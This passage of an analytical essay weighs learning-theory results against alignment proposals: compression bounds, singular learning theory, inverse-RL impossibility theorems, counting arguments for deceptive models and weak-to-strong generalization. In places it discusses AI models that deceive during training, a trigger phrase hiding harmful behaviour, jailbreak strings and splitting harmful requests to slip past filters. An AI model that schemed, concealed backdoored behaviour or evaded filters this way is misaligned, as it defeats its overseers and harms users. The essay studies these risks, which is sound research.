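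For CIFAR-10, Wilson cites a bound from this family that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. Even with no training errors, the simple formula above gives that figure only if the network is compressed to about 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte. The guarantee covers the compressed network, which may behave differently from the original. Nagarajan and Kolter had already objected in 2019 that the tightest bounds applied only to compressed or otherwise modified networks. They also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds become nearly vacuous for the unmodified classifiers in their examples.

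### Numbers for language models

The bound has to be modified for language models, partly because the words in a document depend on one another. An earlier attempt treated whole documents as the examples and produced a non-vacuous bound, but only after compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which severely degraded its performance.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the error in predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. It measures this error as a loss of ln(1/p) nats, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Giving 50,000 tokens equal probability results in a loss of about 11 nats, so a bound above that is vacuous.

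Their bound limits how far the compressed model's true loss can exceed the original model's training loss:

gap ≤ C × ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss

Here V is the number of possible tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The rounding loss is the increase in loss from storing each parameter in only a few bits. The complexity C is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits per parameter, times the ratio of parameters to training tokens.

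Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter. The gap is at most about 1.8 nats, two thirds of it from the first term, so a model with a training loss of 2 nats has a true loss of at most about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to about 45. The guarantee is loose, but 45 is far better than 50,000.

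They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but dropped the largest because rounding degraded it too much. Among the rest, the bound improved as the models grew. Larger models were trained on proportionally more tokens, their loss varied less, and rounding degraded them less.

Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information the models absorb from their training data, by adding up the amounts by which the loss during training exceeded the final loss. The estimate grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of parameters. For the Pythia models, a bound based on this estimate is weaker than the one based on rounding, but the estimate should become the better measure of complexity somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters. They acknowledge that they can't explain why the complexity is so low.

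### Wilson's argument and a reply

Wilson concludes from bounds like these that deep learning never required rethinking generalization. He argues that the supposedly mysterious behaviour also occurs in much simpler models. One example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power, trained with a penalty that grows with the power. If the penalty doubles at each step, a coefficient on x^10 is penalized 1,024 times as heavily as an equally large constant term. The polynomial learns a straight line when the data points lie on one, but when given pure noise, it uses the higher powers to fit the noise exactly, much as Inception fitted random labels.

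He offers a similar explanation of double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its test error may fall, rise until the model can just fit all the training data, and then fall again. Physicists had described the second fall by 1989, and it occurs in ordinary linear regression, though it looks strange to anyone who expects larger models to overfit more.

Suppose there are 100 training examples, and each feature is a noisy copy of the quantity to predict. With 100 features, usually only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and it tends to include large positive and negative weights that reproduce chance patterns in the sample. With 10,000 features, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly. The standard method picks the one with the smallest weights, which spreads the prediction over many features, so much of their noise averages out.

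Wilson thinks something similar happens in deep networks because good solutions that are easy to compress take up a growing share of the possible parameter settings. He cites experiments in which researchers guessed parameters at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as normally trained ones. He says it is still an open question why larger networks tend toward compressible solutions.

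Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the classical theory survives but doubt that Wilson's account explains much. The classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class to generalization without assuming that simple rules are more likely to be true. Newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of individual rules, which depends on the language used to describe them. The curves sin(ax) have only one adjustable number, yet they form a class with infinite VC dimension. A compression bound applies to individual rules, but it is tight only if rules that fit the data are short in the chosen language. Calling the preference for short rules Occam's razor can make a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

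I would separate two uses of the bound here.

 

A developer can certify a finished network from its training error and compressed size alone, and the guarantee holds whether or not the world is simple. But explaining why the network compressed so well, or predicting that the next one will, requires an assumption about the data. Wilson's case is therefore strong for certification, while the objection is strong for explanation and for prediction, which alignment proposals for systems that nobody has built need.

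### Singular learning theory

Some researchers think such predictions require a different theory. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, covers models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Most of its results concern a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and updates it as data arrive.

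The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a solution is. Simple solutions have a low λ and lie in broad regions where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Suppose U and V are regions around two solutions, with average losses L_U and L_V on n examples. For large n, the Bayesian learner's odds between them are approximately

ln(odds of U over V) ≈ n × (L_V − L_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) × ln n

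The first term favours the more accurate solution and the second favours the simpler one. Suppose, as an invented example, that U's loss is 0.001 higher than V's and its λ is 50 lower. The learner then favours U until it has seen about 670,000 examples, and the more accurate V after that.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this to alignment by letting U be a simple but misaligned solution and V a complex but aligned one. A learner could prefer U even though the training data favour V. If both fit the data equally well, the first term disappears, and more data of the same kind strengthens the preference for U. The simplicity bias that helps Wilson explain why networks generalize could also lead them to the wrong goals. The emergent-misalignment experiments fit this pattern, since the broadly harmful solution required a smaller change to the parameters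 than the narrowly harmful one.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that most current alignment techniques work by changing the training data, which affects a model's internal structure only indirectly. Two models can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in different ways and behave differently outside it. The researchers conclude that developers need to understand how data shape structure, and that they can't learn this from testing alone.

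The formula doesn't establish that aligned solutions are more complex than misaligned ones. It also describes Bayesian learners, and gradient descent may not reach the solutions that a Bayesian learner finds most probable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the theory has been a useful guide in experiments on how real networks develop.

### The prospect of a mechanics of learning

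In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic that researchers can close such gaps. They expect a theory resembling physics, which they call "learning mechanics", that would describe the training process and accurately predict average behaviour instead of proving limits on the worst case. They count singular learning theory as an attempt to reach the same goal with different tools. They also think Wilson's answer is right in outline, but want to know how training produces the preference for simple solutions.

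One of their best examples concerns the learning rate. The best rate normally changes as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at every size. Theorists worked out how to rescale a network so that the best rate stays nearly constant, which lets engineers tune a small network and use the same setting for a large one. The theory describes networks of infinite width, though, and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

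Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning. The successes they describe mostly concern how training proceeds and how well networks perform, rather than whether a model will deceive its users. They also hope to provide firmer foundations for mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to identify the computations inside a trained network. Such foundations could eventually help with the problem of hidden structure.

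### Why training succeeds at all

A generalization bound is useful only if training finds a rule that fits the data, and finding one can be computationally infeasible. Kosoy told Petillo that theorists can prove this even for a network trained to imitate another network. Yet training often succeeds on real problems. She infers that the world has some unidentified property that makes it learnable, or that networks learn some class of hypotheses that captures much of the world.

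Like the class-based bounds, the theorem is compatible with deep learning's success because real tasks aren't the worst case. Simon and colleagues describe some kinds of structure that may make real tasks easier to learn. Word frequencies follow similar statistical laws in many languages, images have patterns at many scales, and both text and images seem to consist of parts built from smaller parts. Different kinds of image-generating network also produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point, which suggests that the networks have similar biases.

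Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that a general claim such as "the world is simple" can explain much. They think people may create some of the structure in how they collect and organize data, or the explanation may differ from one field to another. This matters for alignment because a developer who expects an AI system to learn human values is assuming that values have the helpful structure too. If each field needs its own explanation, success with photographs is weak evidence for that assumption.

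### How engineers managed without the bounds

Engineers didn't need any of this theory to find out whether a particular network generalized, because they could test it on held-out data. Learning theory strongly supports this method. For a fixed network and 10,000 fresh test images, the measured accuracy is within about 1.6 percentage points of the true accuracy with 99% probability. The network's size makes no difference, as long as the test images played no part in choosing the network. So even in 2016 engineers could get a tight guarantee on Inception's accuracy, but they had no way to predict the test result in advance.

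This limits the precedent. It supports going ahead without an explanation when developers can test a system on fresh examples of the situations in which people will use it, and when a failed test does little harm. It also counts against rejecting a proposal merely because a network has too many parameters or the available bound is vacuous. But a critic can still reasonably ask what would replace the held-out test data in a particular alignment proposal.

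People who favour revision can point to the informative bounds that theorists got by measuring the solution instead of the class. Going by Wilson's history, this revision was modest, because the basic bound was already in textbooks. Theorists mainly had to recognize which existing result was relevant and find ways to compress networks enough to use it. They did so after engineers had shown that the networks worked, so there is little reason in this history to expect theory to be ready before developers need it.

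### Distribution shift

All the guarantees above, including the one from held-back test data, assume that the source of the data stays the same. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, and note that it isn't in question in the puzzle about deep learning. Both sides of the debate over that puzzle accept the assumption, so settling the debate wouldn't tell anyone how a network behaves when the source changes.

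Consider a network that compresses to 100 million bits and has made no errors on a billion training examples. The formula limits its true error to about 19%. Now consider a second network that behaves identically except when the input contains a certain phrase, which never occurs in the training distribution and which makes the network do something harmful. Both networks have the same training error and the same true error. If the extra behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, it raises the bound by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The bound is correct for both networks and can't tell a developer which one is dangerous. (How likely training is to produce the dangerous one is a separate dispute, in which some people rely on counting arguments.)

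Theorists can extend a bound to limited shifts in how common inputs are. If no input is more than k times as common in use as it was in training, the error rate in use is at most k times the original error rate. An error rate of 1% could become 10% if some inputs became ten times as common. For inputs that never occurred in training, no finite k is large enough, so the extended bound is useless.

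Language models can run into this problem as soon as they start writing. The bound by Finzi and colleagues assumes that the text before each token comes from the same natural source as the training data, but a model that writes a long answer or acts as an agent continues text it partly produced itself. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be more relevant to bound the quality of what models generate.

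Singular learning theory could in principle help predict which solution training will select when several fit the data. Researchers would still have to work out how that solution behaves on new inputs, including those that give a system its first real opportunity to do irreversible harm.

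## When an impossibility result counts against a proposal

Some arguments conclude that a whole approach to building or aligning AI can't work, often based on an impossibility result, which is a proof that no method can meet a stated goal under stated assumptions. A useful check is whether the argument "proves too much", as philosophers put it, by also ruling out something that already exists. If it does, either an assumption is false in practice or the conclusion goes beyond the proof.

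### Inferring values from behaviour

Many alignment proposals have an AI system learn what people want by watching what they do. The usual technical form is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't identify the reward function from behaviour alone, even by preferring simple explanations.

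They describe a person with two components. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observed policy π is the planner applied to the reward:

p(R) = π

The observer in the theorem knows the person's whole policy π and how the environment works, so it can already predict everything the person will do. It still has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R, and any reward function will fit, because some planner returns π whatever the reward is.

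Consider a woman who plays decent but flawed chess. The natural account is that she wants to win and sometimes miscalculates. Three other accounts predict exactly the same moves:

- She is fully rational. Her reward function gives 1 to each move she actually makes and 0 to every other move, and her planner picks the move with the highest reward.
- She is fully anti-rational. Her reward function is the negative of that one, and her planner picks the move with the lowest reward.
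- She is indifferent. Her reward function gives 0 to everything, and her planner produces these moves regardless.

The usual way to choose among many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In any account that fits, applying the planner to the reward gives π, so no such account can be much shorter than π. Each of the three odd accounts consists of π and a few instructions, such as "pick the move with the highest reward". If π takes a million bits, each of them takes perhaps a few hundred more, which is close to the minimum.

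The natural account is probably longer. It has to specify which of the woman's moves are mistakes and how bad they are, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that π doesn't contain this information. They cite evidence that judgements about rationality differ across cultures and individuals, and that people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. This part of their argument is only a conjecture, but simplicity fails as a criterion even if the conjecture is false. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner in the natural account gives an account in which the woman wants to lose and her planner works against her wishes. This account is almost exactly as complex as the original, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

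The observer also can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the observer does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible regret.

If the theorem meant that nobody can infer values from behaviour, it would also forbid people from understanding each other. People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann bring up this objection themselves. They answer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that people can't have learned all of these from observation. They call them normative assumptions. The theorem therefore rules out a proposal that relies on behaviour and simplicity alone, and leaves open one that adds suitable assumptions.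 (Agreement between people is evidence that they share assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are correct.)

### Kosoy's agency measure

Kosoy thinks that behaviour can reveal values after all. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a measure of how well a utility function (a reward function over whole histories) explains a policy. Leaving out the agent's beliefs, it is roughly

score = (bits needed to do at least as well as the policy) − (bits needed to describe the utility function)

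Suppose, with invented numbers, that no program shorter than 500,000 bits plays chess as well as the woman does, and that "win at chess" takes 1,000 bits to describe. This goal scores the difference, 499,000. A utility function that rewards exactly her moves takes about a million bits to describe, and so does a program that does as well by it as she does, so it scores about zero. If the utility function is indifferent between all outcomes, every policy does equally well, so a trivial program is enough and the score is about zero. "Lose at chess" also scores badly, because a very short program can lose at least as often as she does.

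The measure rejects all the odd accounts, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because it replaces simplicity with a different criterion. In effect, it treats behaviour as evidence for a goal when the behaviour achieves that goal better than simple behaviour would. This is reasonable for chess, but less so for a gambler with an elaborate system that loses money. Doing nothing would leave him richer, so the measure would provide little evidence that he wants to be rich, even if he does.

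The theory is also unfinished. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour would determine its utility function almost uniquely, but later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. She also expects the inference to be exact only for agents who are already optimal, whom an AI couldn't help do any better. For a real person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of the AI's greater ability.

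Part of the disagreement is about what biases are. Kosoy doubts that irrational behaviour reflects people's basic preferences, because people who learn about a bias tend to change what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment with the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds. On Kosoy's view, these people may have discovered what they wanted all along. Armstrong and Mindermann take the result as evidence that judgements of rationality are unstable. The participants' behaviour fits both interpretations, so the theorem applies to this dispute too.

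### A slightly wrong model of the person

A designer can avoid the theorem by supplying the planner, but then needs to know how accurate the planner has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this question mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. The standard models treat people as more or less rational. In the Boltzmann-rational model, for example, a person chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the long-run reward the action can lead to and β reflects how reliably the person picks better actions. If the model is exactly right, a learner with enough data can recover the person's ranking of all possible policies, but real people are much more complicated than the model.

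Skalse and Abate measure the error in a learned reward function on a scale from 0, where the learned function ranks all policies as the true one does, to 1, where it reverses that ranking. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards, the error can be 0.5 or more, which they regard as very large.

For example, a reward function could add 980 when a person arrives home and subtract 1,000 one step later. If the person values a reward one step away at 98% of an immediate one, the later loss counts as 980 on arrival and cancels the gain. A learner that assumes 98% therefore can't tell from behaviour whether these two terms belong in the person's reward function. If the true figure is 99%, the loss counts as 990, and the two terms together amount to a penalty of 10 for each step at home. Scaling up both terms can make this penalty arbitrarily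 large, so a learner could attribute to the person a strong dislike of being at home that they don't have.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how actions affect the environment. But a wrong β does no harm, because it changes the scale of the learned reward and not the ranking.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. Suppose one person slightly prefers tea to coffee and chooses tea 50.1% of the time, while another slightly prefers coffee and chooses tea 49.9% of the time. If this is all they care about, their preferences are exact opposites, yet they behave almost identically. Telling them apart with 99% reliability takes about 1.35 million choices. Skalse and Abate prove that nearly opposite reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward. Their measure of the difference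 between reward functions ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts mistaking a faint preference for its opposite as a complete failure.

These results show that a badly wrong reward function can fit the data, but they don't show that a learner will choose it. A learner with a bias towards small rewards wouldn't add a reward of 980 for no reason. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions a learner considers might avoid some of the results, but the designer would then have to ensure realizability, meaning that the true reward function is still included.

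*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites an experimental study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors, but better models reduced them. An argument that any flaw in the model makes the method useless would therefore be too strong. Improving the model is hard, though. Rohin Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the model from data before inferring the reward.

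The missing guarantee matters more for some uses of a reward function than for others. Skalse and Abate point out that someone who only wants to imitate a skilled person can use a wrong reward function as long as it helps the imitation. But if an AI system pursues a person's inferred values in new ways, a wrong reward function could lead it to do things the person would hate.

### Predicting the number of unsafe answers

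In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes a language model will make when it answers a restricted request, such as one for dangerous instructions. Their argument uses the Littlestone dimension, a measure from online learning, where inputs arrive one at a time and the learner sees the correct label after each prediction.

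The Littlestone dimension of a hypothesis class is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner. The opponent chooses each input, waits for the learner's yes-or-no prediction and then declares it wrong, as long as some rule in the class agrees with every label declared so far. One can also picture the dimension as the depth of a tree in which each node is an input, each branch is an answer and every path matches some rule in the class.

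The Littlestone dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. The class of rules "yes if the input is below t", where t is a 64-bit number, has a VC dimension of 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 64. The opponent keeps asking about the middle of the remaining thresholds, and each answer rules out only half of them.

The computer scientists Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this number to within a constant factor from a table of the whole class, with a row for each input and a column for each rule. Their proof assumes a version of the exponential time hypothesis, which is roughly that certain logic puzzles require exponential time even for algorithms that make random choices.

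Spelda and Stritecky apply the theorem to a language model by treating tokens as inputs and possible responses as rules. A response labels a token "yes" if it contains that token. They treat the model as predicting, as it writes, whether each token belongs to the safest response, and count wrong predictions as mistakes. The best possible limit on these mistakes is the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses. Since nobody can approximate this dimension efficiently, they conclude that nobody can predict, before the model has produced a response, whether it will be safe.

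This step has several problems. The theorem implies that no fast algorithm works for every table, but the table for a real model's safe responses may be an easy one. Spelda and Stritecky show how to construct a hard table, but not that safety training produces one. A rough upper limit is also easy to calculate, because the Littlestone dimension never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. For a billion safe responses, the dimension is below 30, and the theorem concerns only how hard it is to find out how far below.

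A more basic problem is that any departure from one preferred response counts as a mistake, although many departures are harmless. In their demonstration, Spelda and Stritecky asked GPT-4o what follows from the fact that the Littlestone dimension is hard to compute. They treated a 13-token sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the safe answer, which gave a mistake bound of 13. GPT-4o replied with a different sentence, which they also judged safe. When they attached that paper, GPT-4o and three other models began with the expected sentence. A false hint in the question led GPT-4o to a wrong answer. These few results fit the theory, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that models tend to repeat what is in the prompt.

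Nothing in the argument is specific to safety. If the class contained correct French translations, the same reasoning would imply that nobody can predict how many errors a translation model will make. But developers can estimate the number of errors by testing the model on a fresh sample. They can estimate the rate of unsafe answers in the same way if future requests come from the same source as the test requests. An attacker's requests don't, and for those a worst-case bound would have been valuable.

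Spelda and Stritecky see an advantage in the unpredictability, because attackers can't calculate the Littlestone dimension either, but attacks can succeed without that calculation. Their paper mentions an automated method by Zou and colleagues for finding strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests, and some of these strings work on several models. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible and claim only that attackers can't easily aim them at a particular unsafe response. They also note that the same difficulty could help someone who has secretly planted harmful behaviour during training, since auditors would struggle to find that behaviour.

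### Learning human-like intelligence from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) use complexity theory to argue that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast for any realistic amount of computing power. If they are right, no proposal to align an AI system by training it to behave like a person can work, whatever safeguards it includes.

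Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and has perfect data about how people behave in different situations. She has to find a program of limited size whose behaviour is human-like somewhat more often than chance. They prove that a fast general method for doing this would also quickly solve problems for which most complexity theorists believe no fast method exists.

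In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers arbitrary distributions of situations and behaviours, whereas human behaviour comes from particular, highly structured distributions. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that such data are among the hard cases, and account for the inductive biases of actual learning systems, which may suit this kind of data.

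Guerzhoy's objection seems right, and the check supports it. The proof uses no particular fact about people, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct category for each photograph". The same reasoning would then imply that learning to classify photographs even slightly better than chance is intractable. But the networks in the random-label experiment did far better than chance on new photographs when trained on the true labels.

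A defender could correctly answer that intractability describes how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, so success at one size doesn't refute the theorem. But this point weakens the conclusion about AI just as much, because human intelligence also has a fixed size, and engineers don't need a method that works for every larger version of the problem. This removes one argument that learning from data can't produce human-like intelligence, but doesn't show that such learning will succeed.

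### Counting deceptive models

The counting argument for deception isn't a theorem, but people use it much like one, to conclude that ordinary training is likely to fail. Many possible models would behave well in training. Some have the goal that the developers intended, while others have a different goal and behave well only so that they can pursue it later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to do this, but few goals match what the developers intended. Proponents infer that most models that fit the training data are deceptive, and that training will probably produce one of them.

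In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) prefers a looser version of this argument. He thinks that because so many goals could lead to deception, we should assign it a substantial probability unless we have some further reason to expect training to avoid it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same reasoning implies that neural networks never generalize. For example, there are 10^10,000 ways to assign CIFAR-10's ten categories to its 10,000 test photographs, and all of them are compatible with a perfect fit to the training data. Fewer than one in 10^80 of these assignments labels even 20% of the photographs correctly. Anyone who considered all the assignments equally likely would be practically certain that a trained network would do little better than guessing. This mistake resembles the equal weighting of worlds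 in the averaged no-free-lunch theorem.

Evan Hubinger, who had raised the possibility of a deceptive network in the exchange about Cohen's imitation learner, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning complete lists of inputs and outputs, when they should have counted the programs or parameter settings that produce those functions. If a computer reads a long random string of bits as a program, the chance that the string begins with a particular 100-bit program is 2^(−100), whatever comes after it. Shorter programs therefore take up a much larger share of the possible strings.

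This way of counting does predict generalization. Memorizing CIFAR-10's real training labels takes about 166,000 bits. If a program could fit them in 100,000 bits (an invented figure) by using regularities in the photographs, it would outweigh all the memorizing programs together by a factor of about 2^66,000. The random-guessing experiments that Wilson cites also suggest that counting parameter settings can predict generalization reasonably well.

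So Hubinger's version survives the objection, but the number of possible deceptive goals is no longer enough to establish its conclusion. Suppose that an aligned model and a deceptive one share the same abilities, that it takes a bits to specify the intended goal, and that it takes d bits to add the reasoning needed for deception. A deceptive model could have almost any goal, so deceptive models as a group lose hardly any weight for specifying one. The odds are then roughly

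deceptive : aligned = 2^(a − d) : 1

If a is 100 and d is 80, deception is about a million times more likely, and if the values are swapped, it is about a million times less likely. Nobody has measured either number, and a could be small if the model has already learned a concept close to the intended goal. The calculation also assumes that a goal is a separate part of a model, which training could replace without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks work like this. Gradient descent may also favour some programs for reasons other than their length, so even good estimates of a and d wouldn't be enough to show how likely deception is.

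### Success at a different task

The fact that networks generalize refutes the version of the counting argument that gives every function equal weight. It is not evidence that trained networks are honest, because a deceptive network would generalize too. Something that exists can refute an argument only if the argument rules it out.

The other cases have the same limit. A network that classifies photographs shows that some real data are learnable, but photographs may have little structure in common with human values. People can often work out each other's goals, but they share assumptions that an AI system might lack. An AI system might also pursue an inferred goal to extremes where small errors become serious. Chan and colleagues found an improvement with better models of people, but it doesn't supply the guarantee that Skalse and Abate showed to be missing.

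Failing to find a counterexample to an impossibility result is also weak evidence that the result counts against a proposal. Nayebi's lower bound has no known counterexample, since nobody has efficiently aligned a huge number of agents on a huge number of tasks, but the worst case it describes may still be rare.

Spelda and Stritecky mention a result by Glukhov and colleagues that censoring the output of language models is formally undecidable, which means that no algorithm can get every case right. They add that the result is hard to apply to real models. A filter that blocks most harmful text in tests shows that filters can be useful despite the theorem, but not that a better filter could block everything. Glukhov and colleagues also describe attackers who split a harmful request into several innocent-looking ones and combine the answers. A filter can do very well on single requests without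 stopping these attackers.

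## Two proposals whose theory changed after experiments

Theorists and experimenters have been responding to each other for several years on two alignment proposals, weak-to-strong generalization and debate. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, and both proposals address the problem that people can't reliably rate the work of a system much more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong generalization relies on the capable system to learn what its raters meant despite their mistakes. Debate has a second AI system look for flaws, which makes the raters' job easier.

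### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by replacing the human rater with a small language model. They trained this "teacher" on correct answers to half of a dataset and had it label the other half. Then they trained a much larger model, the "student", on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels.

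Training rewards the student for agreeing with its teacher, so we would expect it to copy the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues agreed that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should end up no better than its teacher. They still hoped the student would outperform its teacher, because a large model has already learned much from its original training on text. If it already understands the task, the labels only have to indicate which task it is.

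They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct labels. In one of the smaller experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student used features from a newer network trained on unlabeled images. The student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the ceiling, a PGR of 41.5%.

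The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense, students nearly always beat their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap with teachers nearly their own size, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers.

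In the third task, reward modelling, students predicted which of two ChatGPT answers a person had preferred. This task is the closest of the three to how developers align models in practice, and it had the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

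Two changes to the training improved some of these results. The first trains the student on a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own answer, with up to 75% of the weight on the student's answer. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student's confident answers being mostly right, which is plausible for a common-sense quiz but uncertain if the student may be deceptive. The second change, used for reward modelling, was to train the student first on the text of the answers, without the human preferences, which added 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR.

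### The kind of mistake matters

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistakes the teacher made while keeping the number the same. When they flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than their training labels. When they put the teacher's answer into each prompt, so that the student could easily copy it, the average PGR fell from about 20% to almost exactly zero. Even with the mixed training target, it was only about 5%.

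In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did. But these students had no particular practice at predicting what a small language model would say, whereas a superhuman model trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues list this difference among the main reasons their results may be too optimistic. Another is that the students may have seen similar questions, with good human answers, in their original training. The AlexNet experiment avoids this second problem because the student's features came from images without labels.

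### Room for the effect in older theory

No theorem had ruled out a student model that outperforms its teacher. Engineers had seen this since at least 2006 when training one model to reproduce another's outputs. The older theory of noisy labels even predicts it if the teacher's errors are random.

Suppose each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability α, whatever the input. A rule with a true error rate of e then disagrees with the labels at a rate of

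α + e(1 − 2α)

If α is below one half, the perfect rule disagrees with the labels least often. When 30% of the labels are wrong, it disagrees with 30% of them, while a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 34%. A student that finds the best fit among simple rules will therefore be more accurate than its labels. A large network might memorize the wrong labels, but random errors have no pattern that it could apply to new inputs.

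A teacher's errors usually have a pattern, but in 1998 Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell analysed a situation in which the pattern doesn't matter. In their theory of co-training, each example has two descriptions, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to that page. The teacher uses one description and the student uses the other. If the two are independent given the true label, the student can't predict when the teacher will be wrong, so the teacher's errors are effectively random noise to the student.

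Neither theory covers the experiments with language models, because the student there reads the same text as the teacher, and the teacher's errors follow from that text. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) makes this point and shows that a more recent bound was too weak to help. In a simple example, that bound limits the student's error on the examples the teacher has labelled to 4α(1 − α), where α is the teacher's error rate. If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, the limit is 36%, which allows the student to improve on the teacher but can't explain an improvement.

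### Expansion

Lang and colleagues' own explanation relies on similarity between inputs. Their teacher is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could learn exactly this rule and do no better than the teacher. Their student is instead a simple classifier that uses features from a pretrained language model, so it tends to treat paraphrases alike.

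A teacher might mislabel a negative review as positive because it mentions an "incredible" waste of money, but correctly label some paraphrases that say "horrible" instead. If the student copies the error and treats paraphrases alike, it will disagree with the teacher on those paraphrases too, so copying the error makes it fit its training labels less well.

The argument works only if mislabelled reviews have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues call this property expansion and measure it with a number c. Roughly, c is 0.85 if any large set of correctly labelled reviews, say half of them, has neighbours that make up at least 0.85 times as large a share of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, their theorem then implies

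student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 1.5c)

They estimated these quantities separately for negative and positive reviews. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and c was about 0.85. The student disagreed with the teacher on 12% of them, so the formula limits the student's error to about 9%, and a tighter version limits it to 5%. The student's highest error in five training runs was 4%. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and c was about 0.5. The bound was 37%, too high to guarantee an improvement, and the student's error in the worst run was 35%, slightly higher than the teacher's.

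So the theory distinguished a success from a failure on the same dataset, which most after-the-fact explanations cannot do. But this is a single small test, and the method for estimating c is a heuristic that might miss the worst case. The method also needs the true labels to identify which reviews the teacher got wrong, and a developer supervising a superhuman system would not have them.

### Misfit as a measure of gain

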